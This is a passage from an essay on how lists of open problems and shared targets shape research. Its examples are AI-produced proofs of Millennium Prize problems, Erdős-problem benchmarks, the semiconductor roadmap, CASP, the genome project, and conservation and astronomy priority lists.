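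The conditions also separate near misses from solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a singularity in 2013 for a fluid spinning inside a cylinder. They used the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, explains that a singularity of this sort might arise from the fluid's contact with the wall, whereas without a wall "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa later produced singularities without relying on computers. They stacked an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, but the force they needed was no longer smooth once they had combined the layers. The official statement required a smooth force, so it was clear what their result lacked.

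In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed this gap. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C that also proved D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it spirals into a vortex that becomes ever narrower and faster. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

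NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported a consensus among mathematicians that the Navier-Stokes proof is correct, based on the Lean code, but those it interviewed found the 166-page paper close to unreadable. With any Lean check, people must also confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report from after the November announcements, says that people have not yet verified the proof with the same confidence as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and described the evaluation as deliberately unhurried. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and under the two-year rule, nobody could receive it for this proof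 before September 2028.

A proof of C may satisfy the wording without answering what many people wanted to know. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. This would answer the question that C leaves open. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. Fefferman said of OpenAI's result that he was thrilled the problem was solved. He had deliberately given the statement some leeway in what should count as a solution, and a different author could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

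The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appears on both Hilbert's list and the institute's. Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the statement and proof a day later, even though the proof runs to about 17 million lines. They could do this so quickly partly because Mathlib had its own statement of the hypothesis, which two independent tools could compare with Alpöge's. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of the argument.

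The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Until recently, mathematicians could hardly establish that a proof was correct without understanding it, because someone had to follow it to check it. Software can now establish that a precisely stated theorem is true. But as Thurston observed, mathematicians still want to understand things for themselves, and no official problem statement captures that part of the goal.

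### When AI systems work through a list

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, some of them in passing. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by September 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. AI developers now test their systems on these problems, and their work has also been a check on the quality of the list.

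In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google model on 700 problems that the website marked as open. An automated filter removed most of the answers, and mathematicians graded 200 of the rest. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the correct answers interpreted the problem in a way Erdős had not intended, which often made it trivial. The other 13 addressed the problem he had intended. The team found that eight of these problems already had published solutions, and the other five answers appeared to be new.

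Not all of the 50 point to errors on the website, since a model can also misread a sentence that most mathematicians would understand. Experienced readers correct small slips, such as a missing condition that rules out a trivial case, sometimes without noticing. Running a model on hundreds of problems shows how much the list relied on readers to make these corrections. The true number of published solutions is probably higher than eight, because the team could only discover them for problems on which the model had produced a good answer. For most of the 700, the study does not show whether they are hard, badly worded or already solved.

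The research organisation Epoch AI tried to avoid these difficulties with a smaller list. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, all open in August 2026, which Bloom chose as especially significant and difficult. Each is a Lean statement that a model must prove or disprove, so nobody has to grade a written argument. Fifty of the statements came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems.

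Some questions had to be restated to fit the benchmark described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). One asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark divides the question into three conjectures, one for each value. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three conjectures and count as three results, while a proof that it is not 5 would count as one result and leave the original question open.

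In the official run, each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved the two from the official run in every extra attempt, but it solved two of the others only once in three tries, so a single attempt is a noisy measure of whether a model can solve a problem.

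Demanding so much precision also partly explains the low scores. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to the library. A model could have the right mathematical idea for one of the 68 problems and reach its spending limit while formalising it.

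By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch does not know how much OpenAI spent or how many attempts failed, so we cannot infer from the release how a model would do under the benchmark's limits. But the solutions show that a large part of a carefully chosen list of hard problems can be solved within weeks.

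Checking by machine also affects which problems get onto a list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a separate collection of unsolved problems, limited to those for which a specially written program can check any proposed solution. This works well when the solution is an object, such as a curve with a particular property, and much less well when mathematicians want a new theory. Hilbert's third problem might qualify by that standard, but the twenty-third would not.

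### Problems without proofs

Outside mathematics, a solution can rarely be proved. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges*, Helbing (2012) followed Hilbert's model in listing questions for the social sciences, such as how much inequality benefits social and economic progress and how to promote security and peace. He acknowledged that stating these questions more precisely is part of the research, because their solutions depend on empirical evidence and possibly on people's values or priorities.

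Even if economists agreed on exactly how a change in inequality affects growth, health and crime, they could still disagree about how much inequality is beneficial, because some care more about growth and others about the poorest households. A more precise question could specify a measure, such as income per person after twenty years, but choosing that measure would settle the disagreement about values by definition. People who rejected the choice could reasonably say that the answer did not address their question. AI safety researchers face a similar difficulty with problems that have no agreed test.

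Helbing's remedy was to have an international jury from many disciplines award prizes according to how far a contribution had advanced a question, even if it fell well short of a solution. A jury can recognise good work on a question nobody has fully specified, but researchers then have to guess what its members will value. The Clay institute also relies on judgement, but its judges start from a fixed problem statement that any mathematician can read in advance.

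Regli and colleagues propose five criteria for grand challenges in computing. A challenge should address an urgent need, be ambitious, lie just beyond the reach of current techniques, draw on several areas of expertise, and allow people to measure progress. The second and third are close to Hilbert's demand for problems that are difficult but not inaccessible. The fifth is weaker than his demand for exactness, because Regli and colleagues accept that formal measurement may not be possible at first, as long as the people who set the challenge describe what success would bring about.

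Their example of good measurement is the self-driving car. Engineers first had to get a vehicle across a desert, then through a driving test, and are now aiming for full autonomy. At the first two stages, observers could agree on whether a car had passed without an exact definition of good driving. This suggests that an applied field can use a series of clear tests to work toward a goal it has not fully defined. But each test covers only part of the goal, so a car that can cross an empty desert may still be dangerous near a school.

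Requiring measurable progress would have exposed the vagueness of the 2002 computing list, but the requirement would have been hard to meet. Exam results would measure progress on "A teacher for every learner", though teachers and parents would disagree about how much of good teaching exams capture. Regli and colleagues have not yet tested their criteria on a new list. After consulting researchers in roundtables and conference sessions, they concluded that a short brainstorming session cannot produce a truly compelling challenge, and they called on the field to define some.

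## Targets that stay the same for years

Precise wording helps researchers agree on whether someone has solved a problem, but people who each build one part of a larger system also need to know what the other parts will look like and when they will be ready. Computer chips are the standard example. To make one, a manufacturer shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, called a resist, then etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for many layers. Different companies supply the machines, masks and resists, and each needs years to develop a new version. A resist that can hold very fine lines is of little use if no machine can print them.

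With a stable target, all these companies can plan for the same size and date, even if they never meet. Within limits, sharing a target matters more than which target they share, just as drivers can keep to either side of the road if they all choose the same one. But the target has to stay the same for as long as the slowest supplier's development work takes.

### How the chip industry wrote its roadmap

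In April 1991, a US federal advisory committee held a workshop on whether the country's chip makers could develop a 0.12-micron manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Spencer and Seidel write in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the industry generally thought this was technically possible but questioned whether it was worth the cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the planning, under a committee led by Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas and set out what the industry would need for each generation of chips until 2007.

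They planned for cost as well as size. Processing a square centimetre of wafer cost about $4.00 in 1992, and they wanted this to fall to $3.50 by 2007 even as the patterns became much finer. They also divided the cost among technologies, with 35% for lithography (printing the pattern) and 25% for etching and the metal wiring. This allowed lithography about $1.40 per square centimetre in 1992 and $1.23 in 2007. A company developing a good but expensive printing machine could therefore see early that the machine would not fit the plan.

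The association published further national editions in 1994 and 1997, and in 1998 invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The joint roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). By 2001, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts were volunteering for its working groups.

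### The entry for 2007

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) lists a half-pitch of 65 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) for 2007. The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines on a memory chip. For processors of the same year, the roadmap lists a length of 25 nanometres for the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off.

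The working group allowed the gate to vary by 10% either way, or 2.5 nanometres. Printing and etching both contribute to this error, so the group assigned two-thirds of the variance to printing and one-third to etching. Because variance is the square of the spread, printing may contribute 2.5 × √(2/3), or about 2.0 nanometres, and etching 2.5 × √(1/3), or about 1.4. The table lists 2.0 nanometres as the requirement for lithography. If a lens maker and an etching company each kept to their own allowance, the finished gate would be within tolerance even if neither knew anything about the other's machine.

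In the same column, machine makers had to build machines that aligned each layer to within 23 nanometres of the one beneath it, and resist makers had to supply a film 140 to 220 nanometres thick with no more than 0.01 defects per square centimetre. The date referred to the first shipments from a factory producing in volume, so suppliers had to have machines, masks and resists ready by 2006, and the capability for development work in 2004 or 2005.

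The working groups coloured each requirement. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement in a factory. People in the industry called the red requirements the "red brick wall". Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a set of slides by the chair of the design working group, alternatively defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. In effect, the red requirements were a problem list inside the roadmap, with a deadline for each problem. The editors complained that some readers treated every number as certain to happen, whatever its colour.

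The editors also tried to avoid telling researchers how to meet the targets. They gave examples of possible solutions but endorsed none. This was wise, because the 2001 edition was wrong about methods. Its lithography group expected the industry to move from light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, and thought ordinary optical methods would not work for the 45-nanometre generation. Manufacturers abandoned 157-nanometre light and instead put water between the lens and the wafer, which let them keep using 193-nanometre light well beyond that generation. One of the proposed replacements, extreme ultraviolet light, took much longer than planned. IRDS (2020), the lithography chapter of the successor roadmap, describes it as "finally" in high-volume use after almost two decades on industry roadmaps. Suppliers could keep working to the size targets while the industry's plans for reaching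 them changed.

### The dates kept moving

The roadmap's dates were much less stable than its reputation suggests. The table combines figures from Spencer and Seidel, from Kahng, and from the ITRS. The comparison is approximate because the editions define feature size and year slightly differently.

| Feature size (nanometres) | Year in 1994 edition | Year in 1999 edition | Year in 2001 edition |
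|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 |

Over seven years, the forecast date for the 70-nanometre generation moved four years earlier. Each time it moved, the planners expected the industry to return to its old pace of one generation every three years. Kahng's slides repeat this forecast for memory chips and add, "but….so we have said before".

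These changes meant that suppliers who had planned for an earlier target were working toward the wrong figure. The 1997 edition required masks for the 70-nanometre generation to control the width of isolated lines to within 9 nanometres. By 2001, ITRS had tightened the requirement to 3.4 nanometres and acknowledged that mask makers were falling behind.

But suppliers still knew that the next generation would be smaller, that everyone would measure it the same way, and roughly how the requirements depended on one another. When the editors brought a line of the main table forward by a year, the requirements that depended on it moved by default too. The roadmap is therefore good evidence that a common measure and a shared schedule can coordinate an industry, but not that the dates have to stay fixed.

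### How Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling

In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. His "law" described a trend, but the roadmap turned it into a planning assumption. The organisers of the 1994 edition assumed a fourfold increase in complexity every three years for the next fifteen. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that nobody could agree on how much slower a realistic forecast should be. The later international editions started from the question of what the industry would have to develop to stay on the trend. According to ITRS, the main targets also served to counter the working groups' tendency to be too cautious.

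Once suppliers had invested to be ready for a given year, the new generation of chips was more likely to arrive that year. Chip makers also knew that their rivals could buy the same machines. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports repeated calls for a slower pace to improve profits, but says no firm could easily slow down while it expected its competitors to continue. These expectations kept the trend going, just as people left Thurston's field because they believed everyone else was leaving.

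The economist Flamm credits part of the acceleration in the 1990s to this coordination. In 1992, SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, set out to cut the time between generations from three years to two, and used the roadmap to do it. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999.

Flamm also says that stronger global competition played a part, and his price table supports this. Prices for thyristors and rectifiers fell by less than 1% a year in the first period and by about 13% a year in the second. The roadmap's timetable for smaller features can hardly explain that change, because these simple components do not need the finest patterns. Price declines sped up more for microprocessors than for rectifiers, so the roadmap may also have contributed, but the comparison is crude. Flamm was one of the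 officials who shaped the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, so he had some stake in its success.

The trend was also more than twenty-five years old when the industry wrote its first national roadmap, so the roadmap at most helped to sustain it or speed it up. Some of the roadmap's later projections failed. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and 28.8 gigahertz in 2016, but typical desktop processors ran at around 3 or 4 gigahertz in both years, mainly because faster ones produced too much heat. These projections appeared in the same document as the size targets and had the same companies behind them, so publishing a number was not enough to make the industry reach it.

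### Why the roadmap lost its hold

Smaller transistors used to be faster, cheaper and more efficient, so feature size was a reasonable measure of overall progress. This had begun to change by 2001. Processor makers were shrinking gates faster than memory makers were shrinking their lines, and designers of phones and other portable devices cared more about battery life than speed. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car whose passengers wanted to go to different places.

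By the mid-2010s, further shrinking was also becoming a poor investment. MIT Technology Review reported that the 2015 edition of the ITRS, which was the last, predicted that transistors would stop getting smaller by 2021 because shrinking them would no longer be economical. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), published in *Nature* in February, predicted that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. The ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, covers whole computing systems as well as chips. It still colour-codes its requirements by feasibility, and in 2020 it projected memory-chip dimensions as far ahead as 2034, but it no longer uses a single number to represent the industry's progress.

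There were also fewer companies left to coordinate. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, counted four major manufacturers (Intel, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and Samsung), down from nearly two dozen twenty years before. A supplier with only four possible customers has less need for a public plan because it can ask each of them what they want. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung had each bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company developing extreme ultraviolet machines, and agreed to help pay for its research. Private arrangements like these probably replaced some of the coordination the roadmap had provided. They also gave each manufacturer more reason to keep its plans secret.

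It is hard to say which change mattered more, because the cost of shrinking transistors was one reason so many manufacturers dropped out.

### A contest with new questions every time

Researchers trying to predict protein structures needed a different kind of stability. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for decades biologists tried to calculate that shape from the sequence of amino acids. They could test their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew, but knowing the shapes made it easy to adjust a method until it gave the right answers.

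In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, to prevent this. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures have been solved, or soon will be, but are not yet published. Contestants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the laboratory results.

For most of the contest's history, the main score has been the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and calculate what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70.

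In the hardest category, proteins with no close relative of known structure, the best group's median score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. It rose to just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered with its AlphaFold system. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in this category and 92.4 across all proteins. Moult considered a score of about 90 roughly comparable to results from laboratory methods.

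The proteins vary in difficulty from round to round because the organisers have to take what laboratories offer, so a change of a few points means little. A rise of nearly 30 points is much too large to explain this way. DeepMind also could not have fitted its system to the answers, because nobody had published them. Other scientists therefore accepted the result quickly.

Whether CASP caused the breakthrough is less clear. AlphaFold 2 was trained on a public archive of about 170,000 known structures, which biologists had been building since 1971, and it used advances in neural networks that came from outside biology. CASP could show which methods worked, but researchers still had to develop them, and the contest had run for a decade with little improvement on the hardest proteins.

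The score also measures only part of what biologists want to know. It uses one atom from each amino acid, so it leaves out most of the side-chain detail that matters for designing a drug to fit the protein. It is based on a single correct shape, although many proteins work by changing shape. It also doesn't measure how the chain folds into that shape, which was part of the original scientific puzzle. The organisers assessed some other abilities separately, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, and later added categories for RNA and for small molecules bound to proteins. But when people said in 2020 that AlphaFold had solved the protein-folding problem, they mostly meant the part that CASP's main score measured.

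### Reading a genome and curing cancer

Governments have also set long-term targets for research, with mixed results. In 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for a campaign to cure cancer with the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. The National Cancer Act followed that December, and funding for cancer research rose sharply. In 1990 the United States formally began the Human Genome Project to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years for about $3 billion.

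The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule. Its planners had set five-year goals that anyone could check, such as the spacing of markers on a map of the chromosomes and the cost of reading each letter of DNA. They also agreed that a finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Laboratories in six countries could therefore work on separate stretches of the genome and join their sequences later. The definition of "finished" allowed for gaps, mostly in highly repetitive stretches that the technology of the time could not read. About 8% of the genome was still missing, and other scientists completed the sequence only in 2022.

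The cancer campaign had no comparable definition of success. Cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes, and researchers found cures or good treatments for some of them long before others. Most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, for example, now survive it. People also disagreed about how to measure progress. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war because death rates had not fallen, while more optimistic researchers pointed to longer survival. But survival can appear to improve just because doctors diagnose patients earlier. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, peaked in 1991 and then fell by about a third over the next three decades. A large part of that fall came from people giving up smoking.

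Sequencing the genome was much closer to engineering than curing cancer was, so the project's countable goal may not fully explain its success. Frederick Sanger had published a practical method of reading DNA in 1977, and machines that automated it were on sale before the project began. The planners mainly had to make a known process faster and cheaper. That was still hard, and competition from the private company Celera gave them another reason to hurry. Cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what turned most normal cells cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman said at the time that an all-out effort to find a cure would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

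The genome project's history supports this explanation. When scientists announced a draft of the sequence in 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. The project's medical benefits have arrived much more slowly and unevenly than the sequence did. The countable goal probably helped the laboratories divide up the work, but the planners could set such a goal only because they already knew how to read DNA. If the cancer campaign had been given a number and a date in 1971, researchers still would not have known how to reach them.

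### Goals, measures and test items

People who call for a stable target may want any of three things to stay the same. A *fixed goal* is an outcome that people keep working towards. A *fixed measure* is an unchanging rule for scoring progress. *Fixed test items* are an unchanging set of cases to which people apply the measure.

| Case | Goal | Measure | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip roadmap | Fixed: continue Moore's law | Mostly fixed: feature size | New chips in each generation |
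| CASP | Fixed: predict protein structures | Mostly fixed: distance from the true structure | New proteins in every round |
| Human Genome Project | Fixed: read human DNA | Fixed: letters read and errors | Fixed: the human genome |
| War on Cancer | Fixed in name: cure cancer | Disputed | No agreed set |

A fixed goal was the easiest target to set and the least useful by itself. The goal "cure cancer" stayed the same for decades while people argued about whether they were getting closer. A fixed measure was more useful because it let the chip makers build parts that fitted together and let the protein researchers compare rival methods over many years.

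Whether test items should stay fixed depends on what they represent. The genome project could keep working on the same genome because reading it was the whole task. CASP's proteins are only a sample of the ones biologists care about, so keeping the same ones would have let contestants improve their scores without getting better at prediction. Many machine learning benchmarks carry this risk because they reuse the same questions. But when the items change, assessors need some way to judge whether this year's are harder than last year's.

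A field whose subject keeps changing may still be able to keep the same measure while replacing its test cases. In AI safety, the problems shift with each generation of models, so a fixed set of test cases may go out of date within a year or two. Researchers could still apply the same measure to new cases if they agreed on what it should count.

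## Who writes the list and who follows it

For a field to share a measure or a set of problems, somebody has to choose it and other people have to act on the choice. Organisers often say that a list has buy-in, which may mean that researchers and funders helped to draft it, endorsed it by signing or citing it, or changed their work or spending because of it. Only the change in work or spending can affect the field, and people can draft or endorse a list without changing either.

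In health research, a list of priorities can easily be written without funders acting on it. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, helps patients, carers and health professionals agree on the ten most important research priorities for a condition. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of these exercises. Organisers had invited funders to join steering groups or attend workshops, but found that this at best started a relationship and was not enough to influence what they funded. Working with funders after the list was finished, for example by writing a call for proposals together, seemed to help more.

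The patient organisation running the Lyme disease exercise could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group because doctors dispute the chronic form of the disease. Seven years later, no research in the UK had addressed the priorities. The researchers' absence may have contributed, but the dispute that kept them away could also explain why nobody took up the questions. Staley and colleagues know of no formal audit of how many of the alliance's priorities have received funding, so their interviews are better evidence about why lists stall than about how often they do.

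### How 44 people chose 100 questions

The best-measured list comes from conservation. In 2005 the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland set out to find the 100 ecological questions of most interest to British policymakers. Academics attended his workshop, but only the policymakers voted. According to Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014), other groups then used the procedure in fields including agriculture, mineralogy and forestry, usually with different rules about who could vote. Sutherland, Adams and colleagues (2009) applied the procedure to the whole world in *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity*, and expected their questions to suggest new directions to researchers and help funders decide where to spend.

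*Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues in science* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the global list was made. A total of 761 people helped to produce 2,291 candidate questions. The 44 workshop participants (21 from non-governmental organisations, 14 from universities and 9 from government or intergovernmental agencies) voted before they met, and 1,655 questions received at least one vote. On the first day, small groups cut these to 258. On the second, three groups each picked 30 first choices and 10 second choices. The full meeting removed eight of the 90 first choices, then added the 18 of the 30 second choices that received the most votes, for a total of 100.

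Participants could also expect to become co-authors. Sutherland and colleagues argue that authorship gives people a sense of ownership and makes it more likely that someone will pursue the questions. That may be true, but a long list of authors then mostly shows who took part and is not independent endorsement.

The lists attracted plenty of interest. The global list was the most downloaded paper in *Conservation Biology* in 2009, and the UK government acknowledged in its marine science strategy that it had drawn priority questions from the earlier British list. The acknowledgement is more useful evidence than the downloads because it identifies a specific document that the list influenced, but it doesn't show whether the strategy affected what anyone studied.

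### What happened to the questions

Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) followed up on the global list in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list. Seventy cited it to justify research on a topic in the list, 104 to support a general statement about the importance of conserving biodiversity, 32 while compiling lists of their own, and five to suggest topics it should have included. Less than a third of the citations therefore suggest a link between the list and a piece of research, and some of those 70 groups had probably already chosen their topic.

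Jucker and colleagues surveyed 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to find out which questions still mattered. Each scored ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10 for relevance, meaning how much an answer would help conservation worldwide, and said how familiar they were with each topic. The team gave more weight to scores from people who knew the topic, but this barely changed the results.

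They measured research effort by counting review papers published since the start of 2009. Their searches returned 23,611 reviews, and they read the titles and abstracts of 6,934 to decide which were pertinent. They estimated an average of 53 pertinent reviews per question. The numbers of reviews and ordinary articles in the searches had a correlation of 0.97, so reviews are a reasonable proxy for published work. They don't measure money spent or work that never reached a journal.

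Questions that people considered more relevant tended to have more reviews, but the correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, so relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues also identified 21 questions as knowledge gaps because they were in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. That number mostly follows from the correlation. One would expect about 25 of the 100 questions to fall in that group if relevance and effort were unrelated, and about 20 with a correlation of 0.29.

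Questions about freshwater scored among the highest for relevance but tended to have few reviews. In a separate search covering five years, the team found 72% more publications on the conservation of marine biodiversity than on that of freshwater biodiversity. The 2009 list had a whole section on freshwater, so being on the list evidently did not bring freshwater research up to the level of marine research. Freshwater may still have received more attention than it would have without the list.

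### Why the assessment can't show that the list worked

Jucker and colleagues did not set out to measure the list's effect, and they could not have done so with their data. They had no count of research on each question before 2009, so they could not tell whether work on it sped up. They also had no similar questions from outside the list for comparison. Some of the reviews from 2009 and 2010 must cover research that began well before anyone had seen the list. Four of the ten questions with the most reviews were about climate change, on which governments were already spending heavily.

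Even the weak correlation between relevance and effort has two possible explanations. Researchers may work hardest on the most pressing problems, or they may come to see a problem as pressing because they have read about it and worked on it. The survey partly supports the second explanation, because respondents gave higher scores to the topics they knew best. Questions about technological change, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored lowest for both familiarity and relevance. Jucker and colleagues suspect that respondents were simply unfamiliar with these topics.

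The workshop's final vote could, however, support a better study. Of the 30 second-choice questions, 18 got onto the list and 12 did not. People at the same meeting had judged all 30 to be of similar importance, so the 12 are much closer to a fair comparison group than anything else in the field would be. If the voting records survive, someone could count the papers on each question in the ten years before and after 2009 and see whether work on the 18 listed questions grew more. With so few questions, only a large effect would show up, and some of the 12 may overlap with questions that made the list. But the study would need few resources, and anyone who runs a similar exercise could plan for one by keeping a record of the questions that narrowly missed the list.

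### Four lists and the money behind them

The conservation group could pay for little of the work on its list. Some other groups have had more money, and some less.

| Document | Who chose the priorities | Who could pay for the work | Ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decadal surveys in astronomy | A committee of scientists, after wide consultation | The government agencies that commission the surveys | Yes |
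| Grand Challenges in Global Health (2003) | A scientific board set up for the funder | The Gates Foundation and partners | No |
| Productive nanosystems roadmap (2007) | Researchers and engineers interested in the technology | Mostly agencies outside the project | No, but in stages |
| Open problems in ageing science (2025) | One senior scientist, from public and workshop submissions | Outside funders | No |

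#### Astronomers rank their telescopes

American astronomers have agreed on priorities about once a decade since the 1960s. The National Academies, which advise the US government, appoint a committee, and other astronomers send in hundreds of papers arguing for particular questions and instruments. The committee then ranks large space and ground projects separately. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy pay for the survey and for most of what it recommends. A 2008 law requires NASA to commission such surveys regularly.

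The 2010 survey is the best evidence that a ranking can matter. Its top choice among large space missions was WFIRST, a wide-field infrared telescope that NASA later renamed after the astronomer Nancy Grace Roman. The committee created the mission by combining three separate proposals, so NASA had not already settled on it. The White House proposed cancelling the telescope in its budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but Congress kept it going each time. Members of Congress had other reasons to protect it, including jobs and money already spent, but the telescope's defenders could also point out that astronomers had ranked it first.

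The James Webb Space Telescope is a weaker example. The 2001 survey ranked it first, but NASA had been studying the idea since the mid-1990s and might well have built it anyway. It also shows that a ranking can't keep a project on budget or ensure that the others on the list get built. The survey estimated the cost at about $1 billion, but NASA had spent close to ten times that by the time it launched the telescope in December 2021. NASA never built any of the three large space missions ranked below it. The 2010 committee used independent cost estimates to reduce the risk of another large underestimate.

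Astronomers have unusually good reasons to accept a collective ranking. Nobody can build a large space telescope with an ordinary research grant, and Congress is less likely to pay for one if astronomers are lobbying against each other. Astronomers whose project loses can often still use the telescope that gets built. In most laboratory sciences, a researcher whose topic is ranked third benefits much less from the ranking.

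#### A funder publishes its own list

In January 2003 Bill Gates announced a $200 million programme modelled partly on Hilbert's list. A board of about 20 scientists, led by the former NIH director Harold Varmus, asked for suggestions and received more than 1,000. It used these to draw up 14 Grand Challenges in Global Health, such as vaccines that need no refrigeration and ways to stop insects from spreading disease. Each had to be an advance that would remove a specific obstacle to better health in poor countries. More than 1,500 groups applied, and in 2005 the foundation and its partners announced 43 grants worth about $437 million.

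This is clearly action, because people were paid to do the work. It is less clear how much the list added, since the foundation could have funded similar projects with the same money without publishing challenges. The public call probably reached scientists whom the foundation's staff would not have found, but nobody also ran the programme without a call to compare the results.

Results came slowly. In 2010 Gates said that the foundation had been naive at the start. He had expected several vaccines that needed no refrigeration by then, and now doubted that there would be even one by 2015. In 2014 he again admitted that he had misjudged how long the work would take.

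One of the 2005 grants led to a result that its recipients had not planned. Scott O'Neill's team in Australia wanted to infect mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that would shorten their lives so that fewer survived long enough to pass on dengue. The team then found that the bacterium also hinders the virus, and changed its approach. In a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, published in 2021, releasing mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* cut dengue cases by 77%. The challenge was broad enough to cover both methods, and the funding lasted long enough for the team to switch.

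#### A roadmap without a budget

In 2007 the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a non-profit group that promoted nanotechnology, and Battelle, a large research organisation, published a roadmap for productive nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that would follow programmed instructions to build products with atomic precision. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea in the 1980s, was one of the main contributors, along with researchers from universities, companies and US national laboratories. They described how existing methods, such as folding DNA into chosen shapes or moving atoms with a fine probe, might lead in stages to more capable machines.

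The US government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology at the time, but the group that wrote the roadmap did not control that budget. Many chemists and physicists also doubted that Drexler's more advanced machines were feasible. A year earlier, a National Research Council committee had concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do, and recommended experiments to find out.

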